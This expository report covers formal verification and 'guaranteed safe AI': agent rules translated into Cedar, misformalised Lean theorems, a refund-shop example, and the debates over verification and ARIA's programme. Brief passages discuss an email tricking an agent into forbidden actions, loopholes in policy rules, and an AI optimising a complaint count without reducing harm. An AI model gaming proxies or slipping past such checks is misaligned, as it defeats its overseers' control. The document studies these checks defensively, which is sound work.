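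### Agent rules translated into policy code

Many companies give their agents rules in ordinary prose. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (Mondl, Maisel and Brock, 2026) describes a system that translates such rules into Cedar, an open-source language for access rules. A separate program then applies the rules to each tool call. A malicious email might trick the agent into attempting a forbidden action, but it can't change how the program applies the rules.

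In their system, Gemini 3 Pro writes the Cedar rules. A program checks them for syntax errors, contradictions and rules that have no effect, and a second language model compares them with the original prose. The program's checks are exact but don't cover meaning. Only the second model's comparison, which is inexact, tests whether the rules are faithful to the prose.

Mondl and colleagues tested the system on an 88-rule policy for agents that work with medical records. An earlier team had hand-coded 23 of those rules. Mondl and colleagues replayed recorded agent runs through their Cedar policy. On ordinary tasks, the policy blocked 253 of the 259 runs in which an agent tried to change a record, and on tasks designed to provoke violations, it blocked all 99 such runs.

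Mondl and colleagues interpret these figures as evidence that their translation covers more of the policy than the handwritten code. But a policy that blocked every write would score even higher. The study measured how much the policy blocked, not whether it blocked the right actions or left the agents able to work. The two rules that fired most often, 416 times each, require the user's confirmation before any write, and one also requires the agent to restate the patient's identity. An agent in a recording can't respond to a block by asking for confirmation, so a live agent might complete more tasks. Mondl and colleagues also warn that developers may switch off a policy that is too restrictive.

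Other parts of the translation are too weak. The policy tells agents to summarise patient information instead of pasting full records, but recognising a summary requires a judge, so the Cedar version leaves this rule out. Its base rule permits everything that no other rule forbids, so leaving out a prohibition permits the behaviour. Another rule is meant to stop queries that don't identify a patient. It searches the text of the call for a patient_id of null, so a query with an empty patient_id would get past it. Cedar also keeps no record of earlier calls, so a separate program has to work out facts such as whether the user has confirmed a write, and that program is part of the trusted base.

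A similar translation could lose half of the shop's policy if that policy were "refund damaged items, but never more than the customer paid". Cedar can enforce the limit but not the refund itself because, like Schneider's monitors, it can't make an agent act.

### Theorems that missed the intended problem

In mathematics, a formal statement that doesn't express the intended one is called a misformalisation. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes a library of 7,559 mathematical statements in Lean. Google DeepMind and many volunteers maintain the library and have corrected 291 misformalisations in it. About 87% of these were translation errors, where the original text was clear. The others came from conventions that the text left unstated or from mistakes in the text.

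One faulty definition was supposed to describe polynomials whose coefficients are all odd, such as 3x + 1. In Lean, a polynomial has a coefficient for every power of x, and the coefficients above its highest power are zero. Since zero is even, no polynomial met the definition. The corrected version requires only the coefficients up to the highest power to be odd.

A prover can also solve the wrong problem. In January 2026, Kevin Barreto announced that Aristotle, an AI prover, had solved Erdős Problem 728. According to *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026), the published wording was vague, and the proof settled only one interpretation. Participants in an online forum then worked out which version was intended. Barreto asked GPT-5.2 Pro to extend the argument to that version, and the problem now counts as solved.

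Other errors make a problem easier, harder or simply different:

- *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025) corrected a contest problem whose formal version gave provers three assumptions that the human contestants did not have. Missing brackets had made another problem impossible to prove.
- *h1* (2026) reports proofs of eight targets from Formal Conjectures. Two of the statements needed correction first, one because it measured a property of a graph instead of the graph's complement.
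- The Lean version of Erdős Problem 124 contained an unintended extra assumption. Aristotle's proof did not use it, so the result was still valid for the intended problem.

Most misformalisations don't give a prover undeserved credit. An audit of 100 statements in Formal Conjectures found that at least 14 were unfaithful. Seven were still valid problems of similar or greater difficulty, four were impossible to prove as written, and three were too weak.

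The library's maintainers use several methods to find these errors. More than a third of its statements are simple facts that test or support the definitions. Automatic provers also try to prove and disprove the open problems, and most of their successes reveal misformalisations. When a proof of an open problem appears, a person compares the formal statement with the original. Similarly, a human author reviewed all 18 machine-translated conjectures in *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026).

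When a famous open problem turns out to have an unexpectedly easy proof, people have reason to suspect that the statement may be wrong. An easy proof about ordinary software, such as a refund program, doesn't raise that suspicion because nobody expects the proof to be difficult.

The strongest evidence that a formal statement is right comes from people who know what problem was intended. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that in September 2026 OpenAI's agents proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can develop a singularity, a point where the flow becomes infinitely fast. OpenAI used the statement from Formal Conjectures with only technical changes, so its agents did not decide for themselves what to prove.

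The proof covers a fluid acted on by a smooth external force, which the official problem description allows. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* identifies this force as the main point of doubt and interprets OpenAI's decision not to claim the prize as caution. But Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description, told Quanta Magazine that he was thrilled the problem was solved. Software specifications rarely have an author who can explain their intended meaning so clearly.

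### A specification for the refund program

The shop replaces its upper limit with an equation that requires the refund to equal the total price of the items that arrived broken. This is the same kind of fix as changing ⇒ to ⇔, and it rules out the program that refunds nothing. A model writes the formal version from the owner's request without seeing any code.

The assistant then writes several candidate programs. They refund different amounts for a $50 lamp that a customer bought for $45 with a coupon, so the system asks the owner which amount to refund. The owner chooses $45, and the specification now refers to the price paid. The assistant proves that the remaining program meets it.

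Ben's order 9 includes a pair of bookends at $20 each, and one arrives broken. The program refunds $20. The owner would have refunded $40, because a single bookend is useless, but none of the candidate programs treated pairs differently, so the system never prompted the owner about them. The $20 refund meets the specification, and the proof is valid.

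## Facts outside the system, and proposals for guaranteed safe AI

The shop's specification now requires each refund to equal the price paid for the items that arrived broken. The refund program gets the list of those items from the assistant, which relies on the customer's email. No table records whether Ana's lamp arrived broken. If she made up the damage, the program still meets its specification, and the shop loses $50.

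### Consistency and truth

A database's contents are consistent if they satisfy its constraints and true if they match the world. The database system can check consistency by reading its own tables, but it can't check truth that way, because the things the tables describe, such as a lamp in Ana's house, are outside the database.

Suppose Ana could send the same email whether the lamp arrived in pieces or it arrived whole and she wants $50. The system holds the same data in both cases, so a check that calculates its verdict from that data either pays the false claim or refuses the true one. A better judge doesn't help, because it can estimate how many such emails are honest, but its estimate is the same in both cases. The text doesn't determine the answer here, whereas with an undecidable rule it does, but no algorithm can always find it.

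The shop could avoid some false records by claiming less in them. "Ana reported damage on Monday" is true in both situations, and a program can confirm it from the mail log. But the shop's policy is to pay for damage, not for reports of damage, so somebody still has to decide when a report is good enough.

### Photographs, sensors and signatures

To distinguish the two situations, the shop needs data that differ between them. One source is an attestation, a statement by a person or device that something is true. The person or device can sign the statement digitally with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can then check that the holder of the secret key signed exactly this data.

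| Attestation | What a program can check | What the shop still has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Email from Ana | it came from her account | Ana |
| Photo signed by the shop's app | the app's key signed this image, with a time after delivery | the app, its clock and key, and the scene in front of the camera |
| Reading signed by a shock sensor in the parcel | the sensor's key signed a record of a hard fall in transit | the sensor, whoever installed it, and the assumption that such a fall breaks a lamp |
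| Damage report signed by the courier | the courier's key signed it | the courier's eyesight and honesty |

Each attestation replaces some trust in Ana with trust in something else, which can be worthwhile. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 damage claims are false, and that 95% of honest customers and 10% of dishonest ones can supply a convincing photo. The shop then pays 931 honest claims and 2 false ones, so the share of false claims among its payments falls from 2% to 0.2%. It also turns away 49 honest customers. If image generators let 80% of dishonest customers produce a convincing photo, the shop pays 16 false claims and the share rises to 1.7%, even though every signature is still valid.

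*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes sensors that erase their private keys when they detect tampering, so that nobody can use the keys to sign false readings. But a customer could still use an untampered camera to take a signed photo of somebody else's broken lamp.

### Correctness relative to a model

A system can also reach a false conclusion when its sensor works and it reports the readings accurately. On 5 October 1960, the American early-warning station at Thule in Greenland indicated a large group of Soviet missiles because the moon had risen and was reflecting the station's radar signals. Officials doubted the warning, partly because the Soviet leader, Khrushchev, was in New York.

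Smith (1985) concluded in *The Limits of Correctness* that proving the warning program correct wouldn't have prevented the false alarm. Designers start from a model that keeps some features of the world and ignores the rest, and they write both the program and its specification in the model's terms. A proof of correctness shows only that the program meets its specification, so it can't reveal that the model left out the moon. Smith wanted computer scientists to call the result "relative consistency" instead of correctness.

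A simulation has the same limit because its designers also build it from a model. Smith's example is a traffic light that detects waiting vehicles by their metal. Bicycles contain too little metal, so the light may never change for a cyclist. A simulation that includes only cars won't expose this fault.

Smith still considered proofs useful because writing one forces designers to state their model, which exposes many simple mistakes. But people mostly trust a program because it has worked for a long time where they use it, and Smith regarded a proof as extra insurance. Nobody could get such experience with a system for fighting a nuclear war, so Smith suggested that treaties should slow such weapons down.

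### The dispute over program verification

Smith's paper came between two rounds of a long argument about formal verification. In the first, De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979) argued in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* that verification would never give people the confidence that mathematical proofs do. Mathematicians come to trust a theorem because other people read the proof, restate it, use it and find its mistakes. Even so, one published proof of the four-colour theorem stood for eleven years before anybody found the flaw. De Millo and colleagues thought formal verification was doomed because proofs about programs are long and dull, so nobody would read them. They predicted that no automatic verifier would ever report "VERIFIED" for a real-life program.

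That prediction has failed. A small program can check long proofs, including Lean proofs with millions of lines, and verified software now runs on real machines. Another of their arguments has held up better. What people want from a program is informal and the program is formal, so somebody has to translate one into the other, and no formal proof covers that step. Leslie Lamport, a computer scientist, replied to them in a 1979 *Letter to the Editor*. He later wrote in a note on the letter that they had made excellent observations but drawn some wrong conclusions. In his view, they had contrasted sensible engineering with a form of verification that only its most naive supporters wanted.

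The philosopher James Fetzer opened the second round of the debate by arguing in *Program verification* (Fetzer, 1988) that verification could not, even in theory, guarantee a program's performance. He accepted that deduction can verify an algorithm, because an algorithm is a logical structure. But a running program is part of a physical process, and people know how physical things behave only from experience. Fetzer was disputing a claim by Tony Hoare, a founder of the field, that pure deduction from a program's text can in principle reveal all the consequences of running it.

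In *Editorial Process Verification*, Ardis, Basili and eight other verification researchers (1989) called Fetzer's article "ill-informed, irresponsible, and dangerous" and denied that their field promised an absolute guarantee. In his published reply, Fetzer distinguished absolute verification, which is conclusive, from relative verification, which isn't, and argued that only the relative kind applies to physical systems.

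They disagreed less than their tone suggested. In *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*, a 1989 article for mathematicians, Barwise noted that the field's defenders now described it as a science that makes accurate predictions, which is less than Hoare had claimed. Barwise treated the field as ordinary applied mathematics. A theorem about a bridge is about a mathematical model of the bridge, and it is useful if the model fits. Barwise called forgetting this difference the "Fallacy of Identification". Computers suit this approach well because engineers build them to behave like their models, and Barwise judged those models better than average.

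Fetzer's objection therefore has little practical force against the shop's CHECK on refund totals. The physical computer could fail to carry out the comparison, but very rarely does. Smith's objection matters far more for "arrived broken", because customers, unlike computers, are not built to match a model, and they may not be as honest as the model assumes.

### A world model, a specification and a verifier

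Some AI researchers want to extend proofs to an AI system's effects on the world. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, propose that even an AI system nobody understands should have to supply a safety proof for each action it recommends. This applies the idea behind proof-carrying code to a power station or a laboratory instead of a packet filter. They argue that physical, digital and social systems can all have precise formal models. They claim that building systems that provably meet human requirements is the only way to guarantee control of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with the full range of human abilities.

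The position paper by Dalrymple and colleagues, which has 17 authors, turns this and related proposals into a general scheme. A "guaranteed safe" AI system has a quantitative safety guarantee produced by three components:

- The world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world, including what is uncertain.
- The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable.
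- The verifier produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of failure, that the system meets the specification relative to the world model.

Without a world model, a proof can cover only the relation between inputs and outputs, such as the rule that a refund never exceeds the payment. Proving that the shop gives refunds only for lamps that arrived broken would require a model of lamps, couriers and customers, because that rule is about an outcome.

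Dalrymple and colleagues rank the options for each component by how much safety they would give if they worked. The three scales are separate, so level 5 on one is not equivalent to level 5 on another.

| Level | World model | Safety specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none, only assumptions hidden in the training data | none | no quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | a trained simulator that nobody can inspect | the intuitions of human judges | improvised tests |
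| 2 | machine-learned causal models, tested against scientists' models | ordinary language, interpreted by an AI | a standard set of tests |
| 3 | causal models that experts have fully audited | handwritten rules for limited properties | test templates with random details |
| 4 | models proved to be sound simplifications of physical laws | logic, with learned components for human concepts | an automated search for inputs that cause failures |
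| 5 | none, because the specification must hold in every possible world | rules assembled by AI from parts that people have audited | a search that also examines the system's internal states |
| 6 | | handwritten rules for comprehensive properties | a search that would cover every input if it ran forever |
| 7 | | everything people want, in every context | levels 5 and 6 combined |
| 8 | | | the same, with known coverage after a limited time |
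| 9 | | | a sound upper limit on the probability of failure, which may be zero |
| 10 | | | the same, with a proof short enough for people to check |

"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" says that a strong guarantee requires a verifier at level 8 or above. The shop's limit on refund totals has a level 3 specification. It is at level 5 on the world model scale, where no world model is needed, because it constrains the stored values whatever happens outside the system. The judge that reads refund emails applies a level 2 specification.

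### Whether a world model can be accurate enough

The most obvious objection is that the world is too complicated to model. *On Controllability of AI* (2020), which predates both proposals, quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who doubted that a safety proof based on current physics would stay relevant after physics was next revised. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that existing theories are accurate enough within known limits, and that a specification can forbid taking the system outside those limits. They concede that even a perfect theory of physics would not be enough, because whether a molecule is poisonous also depends on facts about human cells.

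Because people are harder to model than molecules, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a model that lists a range of possible human behaviours without predicting which will occur, and a proof that covers the whole range. This allows for uncertainty but limits what anyone can prove. If the shop's model allows a customer to send any email and any photo, the shop can still prove that it never pays a customer more than $80 a day. But it can't prove that it pays only for lamps that arrived broken, because the range includes customers who lie convincingly.

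Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that accurate world models should be possible, because an AI system able to carry out complicated dangerous plans must operate in a fairly predictable world. This inference seems hasty, since a dangerous system only needs to predict the results of the one plan it chooses, while a guarantee has to cover every plan it might choose. They also reply, more convincingly, that every approach to safety relies on some beliefs about the world, and that a world model at least states those beliefs where critics can find the mistakes.

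### Whether probabilities avoid the demand for certainty

Fetzer's argument was against conclusive guarantees, and guaranteed safe AI doesn't require one. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple bound. Suppose a proof shows that a system obeys its specification for n steps according to the world model, and the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. Then the system obeys the specification in the real world with probability at least

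(1 − ε)ⁿ

If ε is one in a thousand, the bound is about 90% for 100 steps but 37% for 1,000. A 99% bound for 1,000 steps requires an ε of about one in 100,000.

ε measures the gap between the model and the world, so the verifier can't supply it and somebody has to estimate it from experience. Supporting a figure of one in 100,000 with 95% confidence would take about 300,000 independent steps without a single model error, under conditions that stay the same. Conditions may change, however. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of human drivers who become more aggressive around self-driving cars once they are used to them, which could invalidate an earlier safety record.

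Probabilities answer the complaint that nothing physical is certain, but the guarantee still depends on evidence from outside the proof. Engineers in other fields accept this. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better theory later brought the rate below 0.4% per decade. De Millo and colleagues had used bridges to make nearly the opposite point, that engineers build reliable structures without proving that they will stand. Both are right about bridges, whose builders could compare their models with a long record of real loads and collapses. No comparable record exists for advanced AI systems, and waiting for one could be dangerous.

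Dalrymple and colleagues also recommend a monitor that compares the predictions of the system's model with events and switches control to a simpler backup if they diverge. They suggest letting the system run only for a limited period, which keeps n small. These measures work best when errors appear before the damage is done.

### Whether anyone can specify harm

Even with a perfect world model, somebody has to define what the system must avoid. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss a chatbot that should never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful depends on many facts about the person who follows it, and people disagree about borderline cases. A measurable substitute, such as the number of complaints, may track harm well until a powerful system optimises for it, because the system could then reduce complaints without reducing harm.

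The researchers' most practical reply is to specify the whole system instead of its parts. Engineers can require a car not to hit anything, even though nobody can write a complete formal definition of what a pedestrian looks like to a camera. Another option is a rule that is stricter than necessary. AI can also help by proposing specifications and finding cases where two of them give different results. Dalrymple and colleagues add that most other approaches to AI safety also need a formal account of what the system should aim for. The comparison is fair, but it doesn't make harm easier to define.

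The car example works because a collision is a physical event with a fairly clear boundary. Manipulation and unfair treatment have no such boundary, so the method is most promising for systems with narrow tasks.

### Which domains have working examples

Formal guarantees already exist in several such domains:

| Domain | What the guarantee covers | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| seL4, the core of an operating system | the code behaves as its specification requires | the hardware behaves as modelled |
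| Controllers for robots, drones and other machines | the machine stays within a safe region, or a collision is sufficiently unlikely | the model of the machine and its surroundings is accurate |
| Translation of some simple programs into another language | the old and new programs give the same results | the definition of "the same" is right |

The seL4 example has had the hardest practical test. DARPA, the American defence research agency, used seL4 and other verified components in its HACMS programme. In *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 plan of a British research programme, Ammann reports that these components withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a crewed helicopter. The proofs concerned software, though, and did not establish that the whole helicopter was safe to fly.

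In all three domains, engineers either built the thing they modelled or could choose where it operates. Dalrymple and colleagues also describe guaranteed medical diagnosis, household robots and climate intervention, but as research goals. Their list of easier targets includes a machine that nobody can log into without the right credentials and a DNA synthesiser that can't make certain pathogens. A proof could guarantee that the synthesiser refuses every sequence on a given list, but biologists would have to determine whether the list contains every dangerous sequence.

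Narrow guarantees like these are worth having, as Dalrymple and colleagues say, but they fall far short of Tegmark and Omohundro's goal. A secure login protects one machine from an AI system but doesn't stop the system from doing harm elsewhere.

### What the UK programme is building now

The largest test of these ideas in this report is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). David Dalrymple, the position paper's first author, designed it. It began in 2024 and aimed to show that AI could do valuable work in critical industries under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build support for a rule that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies its outputs.

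ARIA has since changed course twice. It stopped a planned project to develop specialised AI for writing models and proofs. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general models were improving so fast they would probably gain most of the necessary skills anyway. ARIA moved the £18 million for that work into tools that any model can use.

It then cancelled a second round of funding for applications that control physical processes. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page says the programme had assumed that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available, and that this proved wrong. Ammann, who has replaced Dalrymple as director, adds that international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. It is spending £22 million on eight projects that use AI to verify production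 software and hardware. Their targets include code on millions of Android devices and the containment of AI agents. The programme ends in 2027.

Some work outside cybersecurity continues. One team has interviewed more than 80 people in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of their processes. The University of Oxford (2025) announced another project that is closer to the refund shop and would calculate quantitative guarantees for AI that analyses business processes. Both projects are still research, and ARIA's page lists no deployed system with a guarantee about outcomes in the physical world.

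The change of direction is evidence that the world model and the specification are now the hardest parts of the scheme. Finding proofs was once the main obstacle, but AI has made it much easier, as the recent results in Lean show. The world model and the specification have not improved nearly as fast, and ARIA's first chosen application is one where most of what must be modelled is itself software. Ammann expects people to rely increasingly on specifications and assumptions as proofs become easier to produce, so part of the programme is building tools to help people examine them.

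Ammann compares the programme's most ambitious aim to Codd's relational model and the SQL systems that grew from it. In the planned database, a program could make a write conditional on a proof, so checking a constraint and checking a proof would be the same operation. But no proof can establish that Ana's lamp arrived broken, so that claim would have to enter the database as an assumption based on someone's report.

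### A photograph of a broken lamp

The shop now requires a photo for every damage refund. The customer takes it in the shop's app, which signs the image, the time and the order number. A program checks the signature, and a judge checks that the picture shows the right product and that it is broken. Customers who can't use the app can ask an employee for help.

Ana photographs the lamp that arrived in pieces and gets her $50. A week later, she knocks over the second lamp from order 7 and photographs that one too. The signature is valid, and the judge correctly identifies a broken lamp of the right model. The day's refunds come to $50, and the total refunded for the order is the $100 she paid. The assistant records that the second lamp arrived broken, and the shop pays her another $50. The app recorded that she took the photo after the delivery, but this doesn't show when the lamp broke, because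 customers whose lamps really arrived broken also take their photos after delivery.
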